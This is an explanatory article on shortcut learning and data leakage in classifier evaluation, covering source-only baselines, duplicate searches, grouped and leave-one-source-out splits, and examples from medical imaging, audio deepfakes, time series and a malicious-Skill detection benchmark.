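A model can give weight to a shortcut without making any mistakes because of it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, distinguishes between attraction to a shortcut, a switch to the shortcut rule, and failure on new data. Li's model has two inputs of equal size, a class feature Z and a shortcut S. Z agrees with the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every source. S agrees with it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ varies between families of data, which correspond to sources here. The shortcut always agrees with the label when ρ is 1, is unrelated to it when ρ is 0, and always points to the wrong class when ρ is −1.

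Attraction requires only that the average ρ in training, ρ_train, is positive. If S has no weight yet and Z has weight w, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on S is

−ρ_train / (1 + e^w).

This is negative, so training increases the weight. But if Z predicts the label perfectly and training penalises large weights, the weight on S stays below the weight on Z. The class feature then determines every prediction, and the classifier makes no errors on any source. Puli and colleagues' classifier also had a perfect class feature, but it did worse because its shortcut was larger and it could use noise to memorise training examples.

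When the class feature is imperfect, the classifier switches to following the shortcut S once ρ_train exceeds γ. Training is still working correctly, because following S is the most accurate rule on the training sources. In Li's example, γ is 0.55 and ρ_train is 0.80, so the class feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%.

Failure depends on the new source. The shortcut rule has an accuracy of (1 + ρ_test)/2 there, which is worse than the class rule if ρ_test is below γ and worse than chance if it is below zero. Li tested values of 0.70 and −0.30, and the formula gives the other rows:

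| New source | ρ_test | Shortcut rule | Class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link as in training | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Link slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| No link | 0 | 50% | 77.5% |
| Link partly reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |
| Link fully reversed | −1 | 0% | 77.5% |

If a shortcut's correlation with the class weakens on new sources, accuracy falls because the shortcut is right less often. If the correlation disappears, following the shortcut is the same as guessing. If it reverses, the shortcut points to the wrong class, and a classifier that still follows it will do worse than chance. A score well below chance on new sources therefore suggests a reversed feature, unless the test procedure itself lowers scores, as leaving out single examples can.

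Experiments with planted shortcuts match both cases. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained small language models to classify sentences as positive or negative. In 99% of the training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. On unaltered sentences without this cue, one model scored 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when trained without it. The size of the drop depends on the set-up. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples, the same model scored 69.6% when trained with the same cue.

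In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) reversed the cue instead. They added a small tag to lung scans with a mass in the training data, and to scans without a mass in the test data. As they tagged more of the training scans with a mass, from none to all of them, the AUC on the test data fell from 0.84 to 0.02.

### When 21 of 29 features reverse

A correlation can reverse even when no one deliberately put it in the data. In *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis*, Norman and Barrington (2026) built detectors of synthetic speech and music. They cut each clip into two-second windows, computed an embedding for each, and measured how similar the windows were. They calculated 29 statistics from these similarities, and each detector used the eight that best separated real from fake clips in its training data.

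For speech, the difference between fake and real clips reversed direction on 21 of the 29 statistics between the training data and In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings. The entropy of the similarities, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.68 lower for fake clips than for real ones in training but 0.20 higher in the celebrity recordings. A detector that had learned to associate low entropy with fake clips would have the relationship backwards on the celebrity recordings.

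One speech detector had an AUC of 0.970 on test data from its own sources but 0.395 on the celebrity recordings, where it labelled nearly 88% of the real clips fake. The other four detectors scored between 0.604 and 0.680, still above chance, so a reversal in most of the available statistics doesn't reverse every detector that uses some of them. Standard methods for adapting a model to new data made the results worse, because they align the overall distributions of old and new data but keep the learned direction, which was now wrong.

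Norman and Barrington suggest that the speech generators in the training data produced overly uniform speech. Another possible explanation is that some of the statistics may have captured differences between collections, because the real speech for the detector that fell to 0.395 came from one collection and the fake speech from another. Those differences would not be expected to distinguish real from fake speech in the same way on other data.

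### Equal scores, different rules

For the music detectors, the entropy of the similarities had a training AUC of 0.923 and their mean had 0.922. On music from new collections, the AUC for entropy fell to 0.496, about chance, while the AUC for the mean rose to 0.976. A developer could not have known from the training scores which to prefer. This problem is called underspecification. The training data and the test score don't determine which of several rules a model has learned, and those rules behave differently on new data.

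The data a network is first trained on can determine whether it later relies on source features or class features. Juodelyte and colleagues compared networks pretrained on everyday photographs with networks pretrained on medical images. Both had comparable AUCs on ordinary test data. In one experiment on lung scans, the source cue was a slight smoothing that the eye could not detect. When all the training scans with a mass had this smoothing, AUC on a test set with the association reversed was 0.01 for the networks pretrained on photographs and 0.60 for those pretrained on medical images.

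The spread can be just as large without a planted cue. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained large after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random starting weights can't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

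### Does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Camelyon17 was an exception in that study, which mainly found that test accuracy often predicts accuracy on new data very well. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They applied the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ to each model's accuracy on familiar data and on new data, then plotted one against the other. The points often lay close to a straight line, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line". Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training usually moved a model along the line rather than off it.

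The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed new-data accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
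| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

Accuracy can drop on new data even when the line fits perfectly. In most cases the line lay below the diagonal, so the models scored lower on the new data but largely kept their order. This pattern is a reason to choose the model with the best test score, but not to expect that score in use. The strongest evidence for it also comes from re-created test sets. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras, where the test holds out whole sources, and the pattern did not hold for hospitals.

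*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to check the pattern without labels for the new data, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. If agreement on new data plotted against agreement on familiar data follows a line, accuracy should follow nearly the same line, and a developer can use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

Later work found lines with a negative slope. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, among models that differed in random seed and training length. In these cases, picking the model with the best test score would mean picking a worse one for new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative slope by combining a shortcut with wrong labels in the training data. The slope was negative when the models fitted the wrong labels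 and positive when training stopped early, so memorisation matters here too.

Li's example shows how one mechanism can produce both patterns. The shortcut rule is more accurate than the class rule on the training sources. It is also more accurate on a new source where ρ_test is 0.70, so test accuracy ranks the two rules correctly for that source. When ρ_test is −0.30, the shortcut rule is less accurate and the ranking is wrong. Accuracy on the line may therefore mean only that the new data preserved the shortcut.

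Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they are poor tests of shortcut reliance. The 2026 conference version recommends building tests from natural events that change the correlations, such as a pandemic.

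A positive line can also hide failures within the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher test accuracy had lower accuracy on the new data. Some of these groups made up more than half of the new data. A search for such groups will tend to find some by chance, so their size and the recognisable features their members shared are stronger evidence than their existence. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second, although their average performance there was high.

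As of 2026, the dispute is mainly about which changes the benchmarks contain. Test accuracy can rank models well when new sources keep the training correlations, but it is a poor guide when those correlations came from how the data was assembled, for example because each class came from a different collection. Developers can check for this before training.

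## List the sources and see which classes each one holds

Before retraining anything, a developer can list the sources in the data, look for copies that appear in both the training and test sets, and count the examples of each class in each source. Most of this needs no trained model. These checks can reveal that a model could predict the class just by recognising the source, and they determine which sources are worth holding out later.

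### Choose the unit that will be new in use

What counts as a source depends on what will be new when someone uses the classifier. If the engineer's program will run on other machines, each machine is a source, but if it will only monitor machines A and B next month, each recording is a source.

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, applied this test to the UCR archive, the standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. For each dataset, they checked whether "the unit a deployed model would face" appears in both the published training and test sets. That unit depends on the task, even for the same data. Two of the datasets contain muscle signals from the same five people. One task is to recognise a grasp, so the test set should contain new people, but all five appear in both sets. The other is to identify the person, so the same people must appear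 in both sets and the test set should come from new recording sessions, but each person had only one session.

In 41 of the 128 datasets, the test set was not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series. In the other 24, the two sets shared a source but had no exact copies. Another 65 datasets lacked the information needed for the check, so 41 is a lower bound. Only seven had clearly separate sources. The remaining 15 contained either computer-generated data or different periods of one continuing process. Swelam and colleagues never counted missing information as a pass, which is a sensible rule for any audit. AI agents drafted and reviewed the records, and the researchers settled the disputed and low-confidence verdicts.

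File names, folder names, timestamps and device numbers often reveal the unit. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) grouped recordings of crying babies by infant, recording session, device or file group, depending on the metadata available in each collection. If the unit is too small, some leakage remains, because two sessions with the same infant can still fall on opposite sides of the split.

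If the identifiers are missing, an earlier release of the data may still have them. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited public collections of brain scans labelled with one of three types of tumour or "no tumour". The most widely used, the Nickparvar collection, has no patient identifiers, but some of its images came from an older release that has them. By matching images between the two, they traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to a patient, and 192 of these had another image from the same patient in the training set. That rate may not hold for the images they could not trace. The "no tumour" images came from a different collection and none of them matched, which was a useful check on the method.

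### Search for copies

The simplest search for duplicates compares hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Wu removed 1,247 duplicates by matching hashes and file names, which left 1,496 clips, and found that one collection largely repackaged another. Hashes miss re-encoded or trimmed copies, so Wu also compared the clips' embeddings.

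Perceptual hashing, a common way to find duplicate images, gives similar codes to images that look alike. It works badly when all the images look alike. At a common setting, it flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection as duplicates, though Vangala and colleagues found none there by other methods. They instead shrank each scan to 64 × 64 pixels and counted two scans as duplicates if their pixel values had a correlation of at least 0.98. This flagged 460 test images in the Nickparvar collection and none in the X-ray collection. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still flagged 432, so the result did not depend much on the threshold.

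Scanned documents have a similar problem, since different pages can share a template. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses embeddings to find candidate pairs, then compares both the page images and their recognised text.

Grouping the matches can also go wrong. If A resembles B and B resembles C, a simple method puts all three in one group, even if A and C look nothing alike. When Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) grouped photographs of data-centre hardware for *E-Waste-Bench*, this method merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group. They then required every image to resemble its group's central image. Under a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in training.

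The search should also cover any dataset that a developer plans to use as an outside test. In the brain-scan audit, 82.9% of a second collection was already in the Nickparvar collection. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) reports that, among datasets of human ratings for image captions, one training set contained 68.4% of another dataset's test set. The published training and test splits of a single dataset can also overlap heavily. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, across three collections of malware converted to images, 36% to 51% of test images had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set.

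### What copies do to a score

Swelam and colleagues tested MiniRocket, a widely used time-series classifier, separately on test series with and without an exact copy in training. The last column here combines the two accuracies:

| Dataset | Test series with a copy | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Crop | 16.4% | 0.992 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
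| Worms | 13.0% | 1.000 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.477 |

The copied series might also have been easier to classify, so a fairer test is to remove the copies from training and retrain. When Swelam and colleagues did this, MiniRocket's accuracy fell on several datasets. The overall effect is small when copies are rare, as in InlineSkate, or when the classifier gets nearly everything right anyway, as in PowerCons. Accuracy rose on ElectricDevices because some of its copies have conflicting labels. Wu also found conflicting labels in the infant cries, where 349 groups of identical clips were labeled differently in different collections. In 292 of those groups, the labels differed on whether the baby was hungry.

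Removing duplicate images may barely change the score, even in a badly flawed dataset. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 duplicates from the brain-scan test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.009. Some patients still appeared in both the training and test sets, and the "no tumour" images still came from a different collection than the tumour images.

The effect can also depend on who labelled the test data. Lobandi and colleagues put the near-duplicates of their test images back into training. Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points when an AI model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. The AI labeller tended to repeat its mistakes on near-duplicates, so a classifier that memorised a wrong label in training was marked correct for repeating it in the test.

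### Count the classes in each source

Suppose the engineer now has recordings from four workshops and a third class, cracked bearings:

| Workshop | Good | Worn | Cracked | Total | Commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| South | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| East | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| West | 150 | 150 | 0 | 300 | 150 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 750 |

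North and South have only one class each. Holding out North would be a poor test, because a program that always answered "good" would score 100% on it.

Cracked bearings appear only in East, so no split of this dataset can show whether the program detects them in a new workshop.

The last column gives the number of correct answers for a rule that knows only the workshop and guesses its commonest class. The accuracy of this source-only baseline is

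Σ_s (n_s/n) · max_c p(c|s),

where n is the number of examples, n_s is the number from source s, and p(c|s) is the fraction of those that belong to class c. Here it equals

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Always answering "good" would score 50%. A score of 76% under a random split is no evidence that a model has learned anything about bearings, since it could score 75% just by recognising the workshop.

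The baseline should use the same metric as the model's score. For balanced accuracy with C classes, the best source-only rule scores

(1/C) · Σ_s max_c p(s|c),

where p(s|c) is the fraction of class c that comes from source s. In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.375)/3 = 0.825, against a chance level of 0.33.

A low baseline for one kind of source does not rule out a high baseline for another. If every workshop had equal numbers of good and worn bearings and no cracked ones, the baseline by workshop would be 0.5, but the baseline by recording would still be 1 because each recording has only one label. The developer should therefore calculate the baseline for every kind of source that can appear on both sides of the split. For very small sources, the formula overstates the risk. With one example per source it always gives 1, even though a look-up rule would have no entry for any test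 example. To avoid this, the developer can choose each source's guess from the training data and score it on the test data.

The baseline also covers only the sources on the list. If the engineer used one microphone for most of the worn bearings and did not write that down, the table would not show it.

### When most sources have one class

In the extreme case, each class comes from a different source, so the baseline is 1. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) describes a deliberate example, with all the malignant scans from one dataset and all the negative scans from another. Two networks trained on this mixture labelled most scans in a third dataset as malignant, even though no patient appeared on both sides of the split.

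A less extreme case is MaliciousSkillBench, a collection of Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend AI agents. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, combined 11 sources to test programs that detect malicious Skills. Before they removed duplicates and conflicting labels, the counts were:

| Source | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
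| Six sources with malicious Skills only | 5,337 | 0 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 |
| ATR Skill Security | 32 | 466 |
| AgentTrap | 91 | 50 |
| SkillFortifyBench | 90 | 90 |
| SkillTrojan | 1 | 2 |

The source-only baseline has a plain accuracy of 0.83, hardly better than the 0.79 from calling every Skill malicious. Its balanced accuracy is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for chance. To get the balanced figure, the baseline calls a Skill malicious if it comes from one of the six all-malicious sources and benign otherwise.

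The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.935 under a random split, so it used more than the name of the source. The extra accuracy could still come from how people built the examples within a source. SkillTrustBench, for instance, includes Skills with inserted attacks. Wang and colleagues removed seven kinds of text left over from this process, and the detector's macro-F1 fell only from 0.932 to 0.914, but traces they did not know about may remain.

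When Wang and colleagues held out SkillHarm (one of the six all-malicious sources), ATR Skill Security and SkillFortifyBench, macro-F1 fell to 0.665. The detector still caught 802 of 839 malicious Skills, but it also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. The table shows that without those sources, about 97% of the remaining benign Skills came from SkillTrustBench, so the detector may have learned to treat only Skills in that style as benign. They also conclude that the detector mistook unfamiliar benign styles for attacks, but caution that the class mix and the method of construction changed along with the source.

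Single-class sources also make poor test sets. The detector caught 95% of the malicious Skills from SkillHarm, but a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%, and SkillHarm has no benign Skills to reveal false alarms. Wang and colleagues could hold out only four of the 11 sources individually, and macro-F1 on those ranged from 0.33 to 0.73.

The benchmark's rules created part of this problem. Some sources that have only malicious Skills in the main dataset originally included Skills labelled benign, but Wang and colleagues excluded those, in some cases because the evidence for the label was weak. Checking those labels by hand might improve the benchmark more than adding another collection of attacks.

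### Can a classifier name the source?

An uneven table is a problem only if a model can recognise the sources. The developer can test this by training a classifier to predict the source from the raw inputs. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network was nearly perfect at identifying which of four datasets a chest X-ray came from, against a chance level of 25%. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes this ability mainly to pixel intensity and texture, since networks could still identify the dataset when the shapes in the image were disrupted.

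Simple file properties can be enough to predict the class, and checking for this takes minutes. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the class from properties of the brain-scan files, such as their size, dimensions and compression settings. It separated tumour from "no tumour" with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Networks that saw the scans scored between 0.830 and 0.989, including two widely used ones that scored 0.965 and 0.967. The networks had no access to the file properties, so they cannot have used this exact shortcut. But the result shows how closely a file's origin is tied to its class, and the pixels may carry other traces of that origin.

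A source classifier can also succeed simply because the sources hold different proportions of each class. If one workshop has mostly worn bearings and another mostly good ones, the classifier can use the rattle of a worn bearing to help identify the workshop. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) criticises studies that treat high accuracy at identifying an image's dataset as direct evidence of bias in what the images depict.

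A stricter version holds the class constant. The engineer would train one source classifier only on good bearings, from North, East and West, and another only on worn bearings, from South, East and West, then test each on segments from recordings that were not in its training data. If either classifier can still predict the workshop, it must be using something other than the difference between good and worn. This method can't compare North with South because they have no class in common.

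Even the strict version shows only that a model could recognise the source. A probe on the class model's own embeddings gives more direct evidence of what that model has learned.

### Familiar sources without higher accuracy

Lobandi and colleagues looked for signs that their model had memorised its sources, which were websites. They could not compare familiar websites with new ones, because only four of the 9,761 test images came from a website with no labelled training images. Instead, they checked whether accuracy increased with the number of training images from the same website. They also calculated the accuracy to expect from each group's mix of classes:

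| Training images from the same website | Websites | Accuracy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 22 | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| 100–999 | 40 | 71.1% | 61.9% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 12 | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 or more | 6 | 62.0% | 66.1% |

If memorising websites had helped, accuracy should have exceeded expectations most for the websites with the most training images, but it was lower than expected for those. The one group that did better than expected includes all the photographs from refurbishers' catalogues, which were easy to classify. Lobandi and colleagues had also painted out sellers' watermarks in about 23,000 training images so that the model could not identify sellers by them.

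They describe the result as "evidence against memorized sources and not a test on new ones". The evidence is also fairly weak. The 95% interval for accuracy on the least familiar websites runs from 40% to 73%. A model might also learn to recognise a website from a few dozen images, in which case thousands more would make little difference.

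## Hold out whole sources and measure again

An audit can show that knowing the source would be enough to predict the class, but it can't show how much accuracy a model loses on new sources. To measure that loss, the developer trains the same model twice, once with a random split and once with whole sources held out, and compares the scores. The comparison can easily mislead, because changing the split can also change the test examples, the mix of classes and the amount of training data.

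### Score the same examples twice

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the kind of source that will be new in use.
2. Divide the data into k folds at random. Then divide it again into k folds of similar size, keeping each source within one fold.
3. Cross-validate the model on each set of folds and save its predictions. Keep the model, its inputs and its settings the same throughout.
4. Compare the two predictions for each example.

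Let r_i be 1 if the model labels example i correctly under the random split and 0 if not, and let g_i be the same for the grouped split. For accuracy, the source gap over n examples is

(1/n) · Σ (r_i − g_i).

The mix of classes cannot affect this difference, because both scores come from the same examples. The training sets are also about the same size, since both splits have k folds.

If anything else changes along with the split, the developer has to separate the effects. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a system that detects leaks from the pressure in a pipe carrying air and water. The data cover 15 combinations of flow rates. Accuracy was 93.3% when the test data came from later in the same recordings, and 59.1% when they came from flow rates absent from training. False alarms rose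 from zero to 34.1%. But the first model had also received the flow rates as inputs, and the second had not. When Suleiman and colleagues changed only the split, accuracy was 62.6%, so the split accounts for about 31 points of the 34-point drop and the missing inputs for the rest.

The developer should also say how the average weights sources of different sizes. Pooling all the predictions gives larger sources more weight, while averaging each source's score weights them equally. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both.

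### Choose the level to hold out

Sources are often nested. A hospital has several scanners, each scanner has many patients, and a patient may have several recordings. Holding out one level leaves the levels above it familiar:

| Held out | Question it answers: does the model work on... | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | another recording made under similar conditions? | Session, person, device, site |
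| Session | another day? | Person, device, site |
| Person | someone new at the same site? | Device, site |
| Device | another instrument? | Site, and people recorded on both devices |
| Site | a new hospital or factory? | The project's equipment and labelling rules |
| Dataset | data that another team collected? | Whatever the datasets have in common |

Whatever level the data is split at, Baygin and colleagues advise keeping everything below it together. A test on new patients, for example, needs all of a patient's sessions and recordings on the same side of the split.

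In *Acoustic Honeybee Queen-State Detection Under Unseen Conditions*, Abdollahi, Coallier and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell from a 15-second recording whether a honeybee colony had lost its queen. They had 5,129 recordings from 3,285 hives in 47 apiaries, the yards where beekeepers keep their hives, and they tested the networks on new hives and on new apiaries. The best network had an AUC of 0.81 on new hives and 0.63 on new apiaries. For all seven combinations of sound features and network, AUC was lower on new apiaries, by 0.14 to 0.22.

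Holding out hives was a weak test of new conditions. A network could memorise little about the average hive, which supplied fewer than two recordings, but the average apiary supplied about 109, and these could share background noise, local bee stock and a beekeeper's way of recording. The networks also received each recording's coordinates. In a familiar apiary, a network could use these to base its prediction on how common queen loss had been there, without learning anything about sound.

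The two splits tested different recordings, so part of the drop may have occurred because the test apiaries were unusually hard. Still, the 0.81 is more relevant to a company adding hives at its existing customers' apiaries, while the 0.63 is more relevant to one signing up new beekeepers.

Holding out a whole dataset often changes the labels too. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) uses this method on five datasets of facial movements. A raised cheek has a prevalence of 50% in one dataset and 12% in another, and some datasets have no labels for some movements. A drop in accuracy could come from these differences as well as from new faces and cameras.

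The gap can also be small. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), a network that recognises everyday activities from motion sensors had a macro-F1 of 0.967 under a random split and 0.935 on new people. That comparison covers one network and one pair of sensors.

### Three designs on one soil dataset

*A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (Youwai, Phutthananon and Kongkitkul, 2026) held out sources at two levels in the same data. Its models predict a number instead of a class: the highest density a soil reaches when a machine compacts it in the laboratory. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

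The corpus has 2,854 tests from six sources. Youwai and colleagues divided these sources into 162 smaller groups, such as individual publications, sites or states. They used three kinds of model: TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables; XGBoost, which combines decision trees; and a perceptron, a simple neural network.

| Design | Training records | Test records whose group is in training | TabPFN | XGBoost | Perceptron |
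|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,283 | 96.6% | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.791 |
| Groups held out | 2,283–2,284 | 0% | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| One source held out | 878–2,847 | 0% | 0.520 | 0.392 | 0.577 |

The drop of 0.07 to 0.10 from the first row to the second isn't due to training set size, which is the same in both. Duplicates don't explain it either. Under the random split, 40% of the test records had inputs identical to those of a training record, but merging the repeats changed R² by only 0.005.

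The drop to the third row is harder to interpret. One source supplies 69% of the records, so holding it out leaves only 878 for training. Another source contains every test at a non-standard compaction energy. Without it, a model can't learn how energy affects density, and XGBoost scored −0.49 on that source. Both losses would occur even if the sources had no recognisable style.

The third row also shows a problem that the random split hides. XGBoost can handle missing values itself by learning a default branch for them in each tree. When Youwai and colleagues instead filled each gap with the median and added a flag to mark the value as missing, R² on new sources rose from 0.392 to 0.597. Under the random split, the two methods scored 0.819 and 0.817, so a developer who compared them only that way would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The default branches had evidently fitted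 patterns of missing values specific to the training sources.

### When a random split is the right test

If a model will only be used on data from its training sources, testing it on new sources measures the wrong thing and will usually give too low a score. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, consider ordinary k-fold cross-validation suitable when several hospitals develop a model together for use in those hospitals. Baygin and colleagues make the same case for a brain-wave model trained on a person's earlier recordings and used on that person's later ones.

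Even then, a full shuffle can make the test too easy, because it puts neighbouring moments on both sides of the split. Training on earlier data and testing on later data is safer. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of brain activity measured with near-infrared light, compares shuffled trials with blocks of consecutive trials from the same person. Using blocks lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, but by only 0.3 points without four outlying tasks. The largest drops came in tasks where the mix of classes differed most between sessions. In those tasks the session predicts the class, and using blocks doesn't fix that.

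We also need a random split to measure the source gap, which is the difference between accuracy on that split and accuracy on new sources. Without it, a low score on new sources could just mean that the task is hard everywhere.

### Leave out sources, groups of sources or cells

Leave-one-source-out uses each source as the test set once. It needs one training run per source and scores each one separately, which suits data with a handful of hospitals or datasets. With hundreds of people, grouped k-fold needs fewer training runs because each fold contains many of them. Both designs have fewer independent test units than a random split appears to have, as Shulman points out for drone recordings.

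Grouped k-fold can divide the sources into folds in many ways, whereas leaving out each source in turn can be done only one way. Repeating grouped k-fold with different groupings shows how much the score depends on the grouping. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* points out that shuffling the rows first does not produce different groupings with GroupKFold, scikit-learn's standard function for grouped k-fold. By default, the function assigns groups to folds by size, regardless of row order. The study instead used StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling turned on. This function also tries to balance the classes across folds.

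Leinonen and colleagues tested how well leave-one-source-out predicts performance at a new hospital or group of hospitals. They had 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, and they treated each source in turn as the new one, using the other four to predict a model's AUC on it. Four-fold cross-validation on the pooled data overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. The average error of leave-one-source-out was between −0.03 and 0.004. These averages cover only five sources, and individual predictions could be far off. For one network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.14. Leinonen and colleagues also warn that leave-one-source-out can underestimate performance when there are only two or three sources, because leaving one out removes so much of the variety in the training data.

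Neither design works if a class appears in only one source. In the audit's table of four workshops, only East had cracked bearings, so holding out East would leave none for training. The engineer could instead hold out source-class cells, each made up of all the examples of one class from one source. The engineer would remove East's good and worn bearings from training and test on them, while East's cracked bearings would stay in training and not count towards the score.

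As a side effect, the training data now contain East's background noise only with cracked bearings, so a model that recognises the noise will tend to classify East's good bearings as cracked. Its score may then be lower than it would be for a workshop absent from the training data. To check, the engineer can remove all of East's data from the training set, retrain the model, and score it on the same good and worn bearings again.

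### Keep the held-out source out of every choice

During training, developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If the validation data come from the held-out source, the final score is the best of many attempts on the test itself. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two checkpoints from the same training run, one with the highest accuracy on the training sources and one with the highest accuracy on the new source. In two test settings, the first checkpoint achieved only about 53% and 26% of the second's improvement. Developers need labels from the new source to select the second checkpoint, so its score overstates the accuracy they can expect without those labels.

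The developer should set aside one or more of the training sources for choosing checkpoints and settings. Nested cross-validation repeats this choice inside every outer fold. Baygin and colleagues point out that the inner folds must be grouped too. Otherwise the choice favours settings that exploit familiar sources, even though the outer test stays clean. Suleiman and colleagues acknowledge making this mistake in their own audit, where overlapping stretches of one recording fell on both sides of the inner split. They put the practical effect at about 2.3 points.

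Nested cross-validation takes K_o(K_i·L + 1) training runs, where K_o is the number of outer folds, K_i the number of inner folds and L the number of candidate settings. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, that is 1,010 runs. A developer who fixes all the settings in advance needs only the ten outer runs.

Preprocessing should also use only the training sources, especially when it uses the labels. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* gives an extreme example with blood samples from 59 people and 22,277 gene measurements for each. When the researchers chose the measurements that best separated patients from healthy people before splitting the data, AUC was 0.998. When they chose them inside each training fold, it was 0.711. When they instead chose the most variable measurements, which requires no labels, the score was the same whether they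 chose before or after the split.

### Check whether less data explains the drop

Holding out a source also removes training examples, and a class may lose most of its examples. As a control, the engineer can remove the same number of examples of each class at random. Suppose the held-out source is West, which has 150 good and 150 worn bearings. The engineer then removes 150 good and 150 worn bearings at random from all four workshops, retrains, and tests on the removed bearings. If accuracy stays close to its level under the ordinary random split, the smaller amount of training data can't explain the drop on West.

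Ordinary grouped k-fold keeps the size of the training set about the same, but not the number of examples in each class, so the control matters most when a few sources supply most of a class.

### Twenty-five collections of trees

*Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (Lee and Benes, 2026) applies most of these methods to FOR-species20K, a public benchmark for identifying a tree's species from a laser scan. The benchmark combines 25 datasets, with 17,707 labelled trees of 33 species and another 2,250 trees whose labels are hidden for a leaderboard. Each dataset uses only one type of scanner, either fixed on the ground, mobile or airborne. The paper's model turns each scan into seven images and classifies them with neural networks. It scored 85.0% on the hidden test, up from a previous best of 79.5%, and ranked first on the leaderboard at the time.

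The official split is random, so every dataset appears in both training and test. Eighteen of the 33 species occur in only one dataset. One dataset contains 1,958 trees of a single species, and the model classified 99.95% of them correctly in cross-validation.

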